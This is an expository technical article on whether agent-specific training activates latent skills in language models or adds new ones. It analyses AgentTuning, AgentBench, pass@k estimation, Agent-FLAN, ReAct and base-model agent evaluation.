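# Latent agent capabilities in language models and what agent-specific training adds

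## What would it mean for a model to have an agent skill it does not use?

Latent agent capabilities are skills that a language model, a program that continues text, has but does not show when tested as an agent. By 2023 many language models could answer exam questions and write short pieces of code, so researchers began asking them to run commands on a computer, query a database or shop on a website one step at a time, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Models that did well on question-and-answer tests often scored at or near zero on these tasks. A fairly small amount of training on records of such work then raised their scores sharply, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, proposed that the training had activated an ability the models already had. The rival view is that the training supplied something the models lacked.

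The answer affects what a score of zero on a test shows about a model and where developers should spend their effort. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if agent training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, then earlier training stages limit what it can do, and better data in those stages will help more than better agent training.

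Picture a chat model that can explain, correctly and in order, how to look up a record in a database. Someone connects it to a real one. The model issues a command with a formatting mistake, receives an error message, issues the same command again, and carries on like this until the step limit ends the run. Its score is zero. The case is a composite, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, recorded its parts when they tested 27 models in eight environments. They asked GPT-4 to change the capacity of a sports team to 45,000 in a table. It replied with a short lesson on the UPDATE statement of SQL, the standard database language, gave a sound general template, announced that it would now execute the operation, and stopped. The reply contained neither the required "Action" label nor a usable command. GPT-3.5-turbo, in a simulated household, had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop.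 It opened a cabinet, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and then went round the same few actions over and over, apologising for the confusion as it went. (GPT-4 searched the same room and found the soap, which had been on the countertop from the start.)

The model in the composite case clearly knows something about how to search a database, but we need some terms to describe what it knows and how one could check it.

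### Models, loops and training

Pre-training produces a *base model* by training a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Developers turn it into a *chat model* by training it further to follow instructions and hold a dialogue. They use two main methods for this and for later training. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make example responses more likely. *Reinforcement learning* scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

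*Mid-training* makes these stages harder to separate. In this late part of pre-training, developers add selected material such as long documents and records of agents at work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on a model called ROME, describes a mid-training phase that began with about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of structured data on coding and reasoning. The phase also included agent records, and all of it came before any fine-tuning for chat. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a great deal of agent work.

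An *agent task* runs as a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a thought and an action. The environment returns an observation, which is added to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a step limit, and the full record of the attempt is a *trajectory*. The *scaffold* is an ordinary program that connects the model to the environment. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes it as presenting the current context to the model, parsing any tool calls in the reply, executing them and appending the results. The model only outputs text, and the scaffold's parser determines whether a given piece of text counts as an action. *Agent training* is any training on trajectories or on success in agent tasks, by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

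Papers use "base model" for different things. Zeng and colleagues call the chat versions of Llama 2 "our base models" and, in the same sentence, prefer them to base models because the chat versions follow instructions better. Zhai and colleagues use "base" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from pre-trained models for mathematics but from instruction-tuned ones for code. It is safer to call the model an experiment starts from its *starting model*, and to keep "base model" for a model with pre-training only. A chat model has already been trained extensively to follow formats, so a skill that appears in one need not come from pre-training.

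### Counting attempts: pass@k

Generation involves chance, so a model that fails a task once may succeed on another try. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. A benchmark that allows one attempt would suggest that the model can hardly do the task, while one that allows 64 would usually show a success.

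In practice nobody knows p. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*: run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no success. Suppose 200 attempts at the 2% task yield four successes. The formula then gives a pass@64 of about 79%, which looks too high, but some batches of 200 will contain only one success or none, and over many batches the estimates average out at the true 73%. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed rate c/n into the first formula does not average out. In this example it comes to about 67%, too low by six points.

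A benchmark's pass@k is an average over tasks, so it does not show how successes are distributed among them. A pass@1 of 2% could mean that the model solves every task one time in fifty, in which case pass@64 is 73%, or that it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case pass@64 is still 2%. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that a high temperature, which makes the output more varied, suits large k and a low one suits a single attempt. Liu and colleagues ran AgentBench at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely next token. This makes results reproducible, but a one-in-fifty success will almost never appear.

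### Three explanations of a jump after training

Suppose a model scores near zero on an agent task before agent training and scores well afterward. This could happen in at least three ways.

**Interface errors**, meaning errors of format, stopping or refusal, can hide a model's ability to do the work. In AgentBench's database tasks, 53.3% of all runs ended because the output broke the required format. The check was strict and gave no second chance, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the models were falling back on output patterns from their earlier training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports base models submitting their work before editing any files, while *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) lists runs in which the agent performed several operations but never submitted an answer. In an example of refusal, the chat version of Llama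 2 70B met an error in a function call and told the user to implement the function.

**Reliability.** Success is possible but rare, and training makes it frequent. Long tasks make this more plausible than it sounds, because the chances of the single steps multiply. A household task in AgentBench takes about 35 turns. If a model gets each turn right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the run, it finishes 2.5% of its runs. At 99% per turn it finishes 70%. The score has gone from almost nothing to a clear majority although the model has learned no new kind of step. (Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true curve is gentler.)

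In **acquisition**, the skill was absent and training added it. Single-step programming is a clear case. When Chen and colleagues asked for short Python functions, GPT models without special training on code solved close to 0% of the problems, and comparable models stayed near 0% even with 100 attempts. Codex, made by training GPT models on 100 billion tokens of code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt. Starting from a network that had already learned English made training faster but gave no better final quality than starting from scratch, so it is hard to describe the result as activating a skill the network already had.

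The interface and reliability explanations are both forms of the *activation account*, which holds that agent training mainly makes a model use skills it already had. The *acquisition account* holds that agent training, or agent data in pre-training, supplies skills the model lacked. The training method does not settle which account is right. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and that reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to where it started may only amplify what was already there. Tests can separate the explanations when the explanations predict different results.

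| Explanation | Change the format, weights frozen | Sample many times | Train on very little data | Move to new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Large gain | Small gain if every attempt repeats the error, large if the error comes and goes | Most of the gain arrives early | Gain carries over where formats are similar |
| Reliability | Little change | Pass@k climbs towards the trained model's | Some early gain, more with practice | Gain carries over where the starting model sometimes succeeds |
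| Acquisition | Little change | Near zero at any affordable k | Little gain; the score grows with the data | Little gain beyond what the training covered |

These are tendencies, and the evidence in each column can mislead. A model that makes the same format error every time will fail all 64 attempts and look as if it lacked the skill. Sampling can sometimes overcome format problems. Yue and colleagues gave base models no examples to copy and got many unformatted or nonsensical replies, but with enough samples they still found well-formed correct answers. A quick gain from little data may mean that the model already had the skill, or that it lacked the skill but could learn it easily, as with the name of one unfamiliar command. And a skill that training created could carry over to new environments if it is general enough.

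Even the line between interface and skill is less firm than the table suggests. In one AgentBench run, Claude 2 left out the quotation marks that SQL needs around a column name with spaces. It read the error message and corrected the command, then got a second error because the table name had the same problem, and corrected that too. Liu and colleagues report that in many test cases the main reason for failure was the inability to find one's own mistake from the feedback. The trajectory of the model that repeats one malformed command fits two descriptions equally well: a formatting slip conceals its knowledge of databases, or it cannot notice an error and try something else, which is arguably most of what acting in a loop consists of. Fixing the format would raise the score without showing that the model can recover from errors.

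### Why "latent" needs a budget

Experiments alone cannot fix one weakness in the activation account. Training always starts from an existing model, so after any success someone can say that the ability must already have been there. If every success after training counts as proof of a latent skill, no result could show the claim to be false, and we learn nothing about the model from it.

Repeated sampling has the same problem in an extreme form. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once under unlimited resampling. Taken literally, this definition includes far too much, because a model sampled without restriction gives every string of text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even drawing tokens at random would produce the right answer given an astronomically large number of attempts. They rely on results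 at 128 or 1,024 attempts, and Zhai and colleagues stop at 64 in practice.

Whether a model seems to gain a new skill or become more reliable at an old one can depend on how many attempts researchers sample. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as beyond a model if 128 attempts yield no success. By a standard rule of thumb, that result means, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below 3/128, or about 2.3%. The paper then considers a five-step task in which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. The model then completes the whole task with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, well inside the "incapable" zone. If the success rate for each step rises to 70%, the model completes the task 17% of the time, which Wang and colleagues call a new capability. But at 0.24%, a batch of 128 attempts would still contain a success about 27%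 of the time, and a batch of 1,024 about 92% of the time. Researchers could therefore reasonably describe the same change as acquisition if they sample 128 times and as improved reliability if they sample 1,024 times.

To be useful, a claim that a skill is latent must therefore specify which methods may be used to bring the skill out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) allows prompting and steering (nudging the model's internal activity while it runs) and calls a skill absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This strict definition would count a skill as absent even if it appeared after training on a handful of examples. *Elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show its best possible performance, often includes light training too. The claim must then state how much training is allowed, a quantity that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026)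 tries to define formally. Prompts need limits as well, because a long enough prompt can contain the solution.

A claim about an agent's skill must also specify the number of rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model must first look up the director and then the nationality. Zhai and colleagues observe that a model limited to one search per attempt cannot do this however many times it is resampled, because the second query depends on the result of the first. Their tests allow up to five rounds in each of 64 attempts, with a fixed prompt. An experiment can refute the claim that this model, with these weights and this prompt, answers such questions at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds.

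## What did the AgentTuning experiment show?

In October 2023 Zeng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, published the experiment that gave the activation account its standard form. They trained three sizes of Llama 2 chat, Meta's openly available model, on a small set of GPT-4's successful agent runs mixed with ordinary conversations, and compared scores before and after. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). On some tasks their scores rose from almost zero to GPT-4's level. Zeng and colleagues had not fixed in advance how much help a skill could need and still count as latent. They inferred from the kinds of mistake that became rarer that the models already had the ability before this training.

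### The training data

The trajectories came from six kinds of task that also appear in AgentBench. In ALFWorld, a model does chores in a text-only household. In WebShop, it looks for a product on a simulated shopping site, and in Mind2Web, it chooses what to click or enter next on a web page. The other three involve a Linux command line, a database, and a knowledge graph, which is a large store of facts that a model explores by following links between entries.

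GPT-4 attempted the tasks with a complete worked example in its prompt and wrote a thought before each action. GPT-3.5 replaced it for part of Mind2Web to save money. Zeng and colleagues kept only the trajectories that earned full reward, except on Mind2Web, where they accepted a reward of two thirds or more. The 35,341 task instructions yielded 1,866 trajectories, averaging about five turns. Zeng and colleagues reconstructed some of the database trajectories by taking a question and its correct query from an existing dataset, running the query, and asking GPT-4 to fill in the thoughts that could have led to it.

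These trajectories had a weight of only 20% in training. The other 80% went to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, from which Zeng and colleagues took about 61,000. In symbols, training pushes up

η · E_agent[log π(y | x)] + (1 − η) · E_general[log π(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y after text x. The first average runs over the agent responses, the second over the chat responses, and η is 0.2. Zeng and colleagues chose that value by trying settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the 7B model and keeping the best. They called the trained models AgentLM.

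### Before and after

They tested the models on new tasks from the same six environments (the held-in tasks) and on tasks from six environments that the trajectories did not cover (the held-out tasks). The prompts for most tasks included at least one worked example, so the untuned models had usually seen the required format. A selection of the 70B results:

| Task | Measure | Llama 2 chat 70B | AgentLM 70B | GPT-4 |
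|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (held-in) | success rate | 6.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| Knowledge graph (held-in) | F1 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 52.1 |
| Database (held-in) | success rate | 9.3 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| MiniWoB++, small browser tasks (held-out) | success rate | 0.7 | 60.7 | 69.4 |
| WebArena, realistic websites (held-out) | success rate | 0.62 | 3.81 | 6.28 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several lookups (held-out) | reward | 37.5 | 41.6 | 52.1 |

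ALFWorld had 50 test tasks, so the model went from solving 3 to solving 43. Six of the 50 closely resembled text in the training data. For example, "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine" differs by one word from a training task about heating the mug. This overlap cannot explain the jump, because the model solved at least 37 of the other 44 tasks.

The knowledge graph figure is an average F1 score, not a success rate. Each answer is a set of entries, and F1 combines the share of returned entries that are correct (P) with the share of correct entries that the model returned (R), as 2PR / (P + R). An average of 47 could therefore include many partly correct answers. The model has up to 15 actions, must refer to intermediate results by number, and must end with a line of the form "Final Answer: #3". A run that finds the right entries but never writes that line presumably scores zero, so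 the reported zero may not mean that the model never found them.

Zeng and colleagues combine these different measures by dividing each task's score by a constant and averaging the results, which keeps tasks with high scores from dominating the average. The constants match, after rounding, the average scores of the five models that had no AgentTuning: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the three sizes of Llama 2 chat. On ALFWorld these five scored 14, 78, 2, 2 and 6, an average of 20.4, and the printed constant is 20, so AgentLM 70B's score of 86.0 becomes 4.3. An overall score of 1 means doing about as well as the average of those five models.

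By this measure, the 70B model rose from 0.27 to 2.55 on held-in tasks, compared with 2.75 for GPT-4. On held-out tasks it rose from 0.51 to 1.40, just below GPT-3.5's 1.49. Its overall score on four general tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.96, although its knowledge score fell slightly and its mathematics score rose.

The normalisation gives a great deal of weight to tasks that nearly everyone fails. On WebArena, AgentLM 70B solved about 31 tasks out of 812 where the untuned model had solved 5. That increase of three percentage points supplies more than a fifth of the whole held-out gain. Adding MiniWoB++ and a card game, on which the untuned model had scored 5%, brings the share to nearly four fifths. HotpotQA and a planning task called ReWOO, where the untuned model had already done reasonably well, together supply about 6%. So the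 headline improvement on unfamiliar tasks depends mostly on baselines near zero, and what it means depends on what those baselines mean. (On MiniWoB++ the untuned 13B model had scored 19.6, far above the 0.7 of the 70B model, which is an odd order for a measure of ability.)

### From fewer mistakes to a hidden ability

Zeng and colleagues used fixed rules to find common errors, such as invalid actions and repeated outputs, in failed runs on ALFWorld, WebShop and the knowledge graph task. Llama 2 chat made many of these elementary errors, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made fewer. AgentLM, which was trained from Llama 2 chat, also made noticeably fewer than Llama 2 chat did. In one household task, the untuned 70B model repeated a failed action until the run failed, while AgentLM 70B tried something else.

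In their introduction, they concluded from this that the model "inherently possesses the capability to tackle agent tasks" and that their training had enabled it. In the error analysis itself, they only "speculate" that Llama 2 chat has the ability and performed poorly for lack of training on agent data. Where they present the main results, they take the near-zero scores to mean that the model is "entirely incapable" of most held-in tasks. The first and last claims are hard to reconcile unless "incapable" means only that the model fails when run in the ordinary way.

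Elementary errors did drop, but both accounts predict this. If a model that had no idea how to search a household were trained on 336 runs in which GPT-4 searches one successfully, it would learn to try a different cabinet after an empty one, because that is what comes next in the text. The filter had also removed most runs full of invalid actions and endless repetition, since these rarely earn full reward. Any model that learns to continue the remaining text will make fewer such errors, whether or not it could have done the task before.

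The error count also doesn't show how well Llama 2 would have scored without those errors. One could test this by keeping its weights fixed, having the scaffold accept only valid actions and block repetitions, and measuring how much the score rises. A large rise would favour activation. Zeng and colleagues used a similar fix while collecting trajectories. When an output had the wrong format, the scaffold replaced it with the most similarly worded valid action. They did not report how much the untuned models gained from such help.

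AgentLM succeeded on 86% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78% for GPT-4, but this is weak evidence of hidden ability. AgentLM was trained only on GPT-4's successful attempts, so imitation alone could have given it a higher success rate. The difference is also only four tasks out of 50.

The effect of model size is more informative because it differed between tasks. On ALFWorld the three AgentLM models scored 84, 76 and 86, from smallest to largest, so a tenfold difference in size hardly mattered. I would expect this if training taught a routine for a narrow set of chores, which a small model can learn about as well as a large one. On the knowledge graph task, all three sizes started at 0.0 and trained on the same 324 trajectories, but they ended at 18.1, 26.8 and 47.0. The largest model evidently had some advantage before this training. It could have been an unused skill at following chains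 of facts, or simply a better capacity to learn from a few hundred examples.

Imitating stronger models had a poor reputation at the time. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its fluent, confident style, which impressed human raters, but remained weak on facts. Style alone cannot earn a success in ALFWorld, which checks whether the agent completed a task, such as putting soap on the countertop. But the scaffold can register a success only if the agent formats its output correctly, for example by putting the right label before an action or finishing with an answer, and this formatting is arguably a kind of style. Copying the surface of GPT-4's runs could therefore raise a score above zero without adding much skill, as we would expect if the interface explanation is right.

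A side experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives this reading some support. They trained the 7B model once on successful trajectories only and once on unfiltered trajectories. Filtered training raised the model's held-in score from 0.19 to 1.96, and unfiltered training raised it to 1.34, about two thirds of that gain. Even when GPT-4 fails, it usually writes well-formed commands and reacts to what it sees, so a failed run can still teach a model how to interact with its environment. But the unfiltered data also included the successful runs, and a failed run may contain many sound decisions, so we can't attribute the two thirds to format alone.

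Recovering from mistakes looks more like a skill that has to come from training. *AgentRefine* (2025), a later paper on how agent training generalises, reports that scores fell on all tasks when the training data lacked examples of an agent correcting itself.

### How much came from ordinary chat data?

Because AgentTuning mixes two kinds of data, Zeng and colleagues also trained models on each kind alone. This comparison tests the activation account better than the error analysis does, and its results partly support the account and partly count against it.

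| Overall score | Untuned | Chat data only | Trajectories only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, 7B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Held-out, 13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Held-out, 70B | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Held-in, 7B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
| Held-in, 13B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| Held-in, 70B | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2.47 | 2.55 |

At 7B the mixture raised the held-out score by 0.29, and chat data alone raised it by 0.26, or 90% as much. At 13B chat data alone did slightly better than the mixture. The trajectories clearly added to the gain on unfamiliar tasks only at 70B, where chat data alone still accounts for about half of it (0.47 out of 0.89).

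The 7B comparison is also biased in the mixture's favour. Zeng and colleagues tried eleven ratios, including zero (chat data only), and chose 0.2 because it gave the best result on the held-out tasks. The chosen mixture could therefore hardly score below chat data alone on those tasks. At 13B, where they reused the ratio without another search, the small advantage disappeared. For the two smaller models, there is no good evidence that GPT-4's trajectories helped with unfamiliar agent tasks.

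Much of the improvement therefore came from further chat training rather than agent-specific training. Agent trajectories were needed for most of the held-in gains and about half of the held-out gain at 70B.

For the activation account the chat-only results are partly good news. Chat data alone took the 70B model from 0.27 to 0.99 on the held-in tasks, which is about the average of the five reference models, without a single trajectory from those environments. Conversations with ChatGPT are unlikely to contain lessons on searching a simulated kitchen. More plausibly they made the model better at doing what a prompt asks, or less inclined to refuse, and skills that it already had could then show. (They do contain answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this too is imitation of stronger models, and some of those answers may have taught coding or reasoning.)

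In the smaller models, training on the trajectories improved performance in unfamiliar environments no more than training on chat data did. If the trajectories had activated a general agent ability, it should have appeared there too. When Zeng and colleagues trained the 7B model on one kind of task at a time, the benefit went mainly to that kind, with some spillover to others. Acquisition would produce this pattern, and so would a version of the interface explanation in which every environment has its own conventions to learn.

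The results were different at 70B. Training on trajectories alone raised the held-out score by 0.36, chat data alone by 0.47, and the mixture by 0.89, slightly more than the two separate gains combined. The two kinds of data seem to have helped with different things. Zeng and colleagues suggest that good generalisation may require a certain model size. This is possible, but three sizes from one model family are limited evidence.

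The smaller models did much worse after training on trajectories alone. The 7B model's held-out score fell to 0.09, a quarter of its score before this training, and its score on the general tests fell from 0.63 to 0.22. Zeng and colleagues took this to mean that agent skills need general abilities to generalise. But a small model trained only on 1,866 stylised records may also just learn to answer everything in that style.

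Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) revisited the question a year later in *AgentBank*, using 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks. Their 7B model improved on unseen agent tasks even when it trained on trajectories alone, contrary to the earlier result. The earlier collapse therefore probably came from the small, narrow dataset rather than from agent data in general. General ability still suffered. When Song and colleagues left the chat data out of their mixture, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 47.7 to 23.1, roughly the score expected from guessing among four answers. It seems that a model can get better at unfamiliar agent tasks while getting much worse at answering questions, which counts somewhat against the view that improvement on those tasks depends on question-answering ability.

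Song and colleagues also tested AgentLM against Vicuna, a chat model whose makers had trained it on general conversations and no agent trajectories. At 13B, Vicuna averaged 25.6 on five held-out tasks and AgentLM 23.3. They concluded that AgentLM's performance on such tasks came largely from better instruction following. At 7B, however, AgentLM won clearly, by 21.9 to 14.6. Nearly all of that lead comes from one task, which asks for commands at a Linux terminal, and AgentLM had trained on Linux command-line tasks. Without it the lead shrinks from about seven points to one. (Vicuna differs from AgentLM in more than the missing trajectories, so the comparison is rough.)

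None of AgentBank's 16 tasks resembles the knowledge graph task. After training on more than 50,000 trajectories from other environments, the 7B model scored 2.7 on it, against 2.1 for untuned Llama 2 chat in the same tests. Zeng and colleagues had reached 18.1 at that size with a small dataset that included 324 knowledge graph runs. A few hundred relevant examples therefore provided at least some of what the AgentBank model still lacked after far more training on other tasks. They may have taught the use of the particular query functions, a way of searching, or both.

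Song and colleagues also removed the written thoughts from their trajectories and trained on the actions alone. For Llama 2 chat 7B, the held-in score barely changed (from 41.6 to 41.2 on their scale), but the held-out score fell by nearly seven points, from 29.5 to 22.8. A model can therefore do about as well on held-in tasks by learning which action follows which observation, so a high held-in score is weak evidence that training has brought out any broader ability to plan.

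### Separating format from reasoning

In March 2024, Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Agent-FLAN*) tried to separate two skills that AgentTuning had taught together. In a typical trajectory, the model must decide what to do and also follow a rigid template, which contains a thought, the name of an action and the action's input, often in a machine-readable notation called JSON. The researchers suspected that models were learning the template at the expense of the decisions.

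Chen and colleagues' first evidence came from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. On agent data, the loss for the format fell quickly to 0.04, while the loss for the content stayed at 0.54. In the usual units, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 96% in the formatted parts and 58% elsewhere. Chen and colleagues read the gap as a sign of inadequate learning, but it is weaker evidence of that than it looks. A template allows only one correct continuation, while a thought can be phrased well in many ways, so even an excellent agent could not predict someone else's exact words.

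They then split the content by ability. For example, when a model has to look up papers on artificial intelligence, deciding that a search is needed counts as *reasoning*, and choosing the search function from a list is *retrieval*. Filling in "artificial intelligence" as the query is *understanding*, and writing all this in the required format is *instruction following*. The loss fell fastest for instruction following and slowest for reasoning, with retrieval and understanding in between.

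Chen and colleagues used this in two ways. First, they rewrote most of the trajectories as ordinary conversations. The model gives its thought in plain language, then supplies the function and its inputs in response to short prompts, instead of producing the whole template at once. It is trained only on its own replies, not on the prompts. They kept 10% of the data in the old format and added 2,000 examples of following format instructions, so that the model could still produce a template on request. Second, they changed the balance between abilities, giving retrieval a quarter of the weight they gave reasoning, and giving understanding three quarters of it.

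Rewriting the data as conversation raised the 7B model's score from 61.8 to 64.9 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, and from 25.4 to 27.9 on HotpotQA. The next experiment halved the data for one ability at a time. Halving the reasoning data lowered the T-Eval score by 1.1 points. Halving the instruction-following data raised it by 1.0 but lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.4. The rebalanced mixture did better than the evenly weighted one on both tests with about half as many tokens. These differences are small, but like the loss curves, they suggest that the model needed little training on the format and could use more on reasoning.

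Chen and colleagues also addressed models that act as agents when they should not. After agent training, a model may answer a casual question with a template or call a function that does not exist. They added training examples in which the user asks for something that needs tools when none are available, or just wants to talk when tools are available. The score on their own test for such errors rose from 84.5 to 89.1, while the T-Eval score fell by 0.3 points. This suggests that trajectories of successful action had not taught models very well when to act.

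Across five held-out tests, the final 7B model averaged 41.7, compared with 27.2 for untuned Llama 2 and 38.2 for a model that Chen and colleagues trained with the AgentTuning recipe on the same amount of data. The 3.5-point gain over that retrained model best isolates the effect of the new method. The original AgentLM 7B had scored 31.7, so the old recipe gained 6.5 points when Chen and colleagues used it. Most of that gain came from T-Eval, where the score rose from 41.4 to 61.8, probably because T-Eval tests tool use and 22,867 of the 24,703 samples came from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use records. More relevant data helped more than the new method's separation of format from reasoning. These tests also don't show whether the benefit would persist if someone reworded the instructions of a familiar environment.

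The format loss fell quickly, which fits the interface explanation because it shows that Llama 2 could learn an agent's template with very little practice. But the amount of reasoning data also made some difference, which it should not have if the template had been the only obstacle. All of these comparisons are between trained models that had each learned some way to express their actions, so they do not measure how much of the untuned model's deficit was due to format.

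Chen and colleagues draw on both accounts. When they trained on only a quarter of their data, the model made most of its eventual gain on HotpotQA, and they concluded that a small amount of agent data can "elicit most abilities required by agent tasks". But that quarter was about 6,200 samples, more than three times as many as Zeng and colleagues used. Untuned Llama 2 7B also already scored 22.6 on HotpotQA, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where the model starts at zero. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues offer what amounts to the acquisition account, suggesting that Llama 2 does badly on tool use and on their test of unwanted agent behaviour because its pre-training corpus may have lacked agent data.

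## Can a pretrained model act as an agent without further training?

If the interface explanation is right, changing the format without changing the weights should raise a model's score. AgentTuning and its successors changed the weights, so they could not test this. Base models are a demanding test because they have had no chat training. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran six openly available base models as agents with frozen weights. The best fixed more than a third of a large set of real software bugs.

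### Worked examples in the prompt

Before AgentTuning, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) showed that pretrained models such as GPT-3 and Codex could write sensible plans for many tasks without further training, but that the plans were inadequate when applied directly to a simulated environment.

Later that year, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a frozen model, Google's 540-billion-weight base model PaLM, act step by step. Their ALFWorld prompt contained two complete human-written trajectories for the same type of chore, and the model continued with its own thoughts and actions. It solved 57% of 134 unfamiliar games on average across six prompts, and 71% with the best prompt. An agent trained to imitate about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore solved 37% at best. In WebShop, PaLM succeeded 40% of the time with a single example, compared with 29%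 for a model trained on 1,012 human trajectories.

A year before Zeng and colleagues reported 6% on ALFWorld for the untuned Llama 2 chat 70B, a base model with two examples in its prompt had done well there. That doesn't show that Llama 2 had the same ability. In *Towards Autonomous Agents*, Dutta and Hsiao (2024) used the ReAct prompts with eight much smaller open models and gave each one 12 hours to attempt as many ALFWorld tasks as it could. The base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B solved 25 of 62 tasks, while the base version of Llama 2 7B solved 4 of 50. Since the prompts were the same, Llama 2's low score probably isn't due only to an awkward format.

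Dutta and Hsiao also ran base and chat versions of two models under identical conditions, which few later studies did. The chat version of Gemma solved 37 of 59 tasks, clearly more than the base version. For Mistral 7B, chat training made no visible difference (16 of 57 tasks before, 14 of 54 after). Models often failed for reasons unrelated to format, such as searching the same empty place until the step limit, or picking up a hand towel when the task called for a cloth and repeatedly trying to clean it.

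Worked examples may give a model part of the solution as well as the format. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on ALFWorld mainly to the close similarity between the example and the task, and reports that changes as small as synonyms in the examples affected performance. A prompt with two solved chores of the right type shows the model how to write an action and also provides most of the steps for the new chore.

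### How a base model breaks an ordinary scaffold

Most scaffolds are designed for chat models. They use a system prompt to set out the rules, a chat template to mark whose turn it is, and a parser that accepts tool calls in only one format. A base model has learned only to continue documents, so given an agent's transcript, it may write the agent's next action, but it may equally write the tool's reply or the user's next message.

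In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, measured how often base models fail to produce a tool call when prompted for one. They converted agent conversations into plain text and ended each prompt with a label announcing a tool call. One base model wrote prose instead 47.9% of the time, and in 56% of those cases it made up a tool result or a user message. Adding a line that asked for exactly one edit did not solve the problem, and 79% of the outputs that still failed repeated that line. Writing the first few characters of the action for the model worked better, because prose no longer fitted after them. In a small test, this raised the share of outputs containing a usable action from 27% to 50% and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%, even though a few characters of punctuation cannot have taught the model any programming.

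Yu and colleagues also ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified from the task statement alone. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each consisting of a real issue from a public code repository, and the agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Five of the six models solved nothing. One of these was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose finished version solves 80.6%. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 20.2%. (The name means 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.)

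Separate evidence suggests that a DeepSeek base model can score near zero on tasks it is able to do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, found that the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, when the prompt contained one worked example. On reasoning tests without examples, including LiveCodeBench, its scores stayed close to zero under every setting the team tried. LiveCodeBench involves no loop and no tools, so the missing example seems to explain nearly all of the drop.

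Some scores of zero were inferred without running the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave GPT-2 a zero on its longer tasks because the model's context was too short for the scaffold. METR's justification was that a far more capable GPT-3 model had scored zero, and the inference is very likely right. Because base models do so badly in scaffolds, *APTBench* (2025), which has the same first author as Qin and colleagues' later paper, called end-to-end agent tests of them "not feasible" and used multiple-choice and text-completion questions instead.

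### How ASAP works

Qin and colleagues' method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), presents the agent's run as a document for the model to continue, with no system prompt or chat template.

Each step looks like an entry in a technical log. The model writes its thought as ordinary prose under a heading in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It then writes the command between a pair of XML tags, which mark where the command begins and ends. The model writes the thought and command in one go, and generation stops at the closing tag, so the model can't invent the result. The scaffold then inserts the real output between another pair of tags.

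For each task, Qin and colleagues started the log with the first three steps of a run by an instruction-tuned model. They chose the run at random from those by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. The base model took over at step four. Every base model received the same three steps for a given task, and Qin and colleagues checked that these steps neither contained the fix nor directly revealed it.

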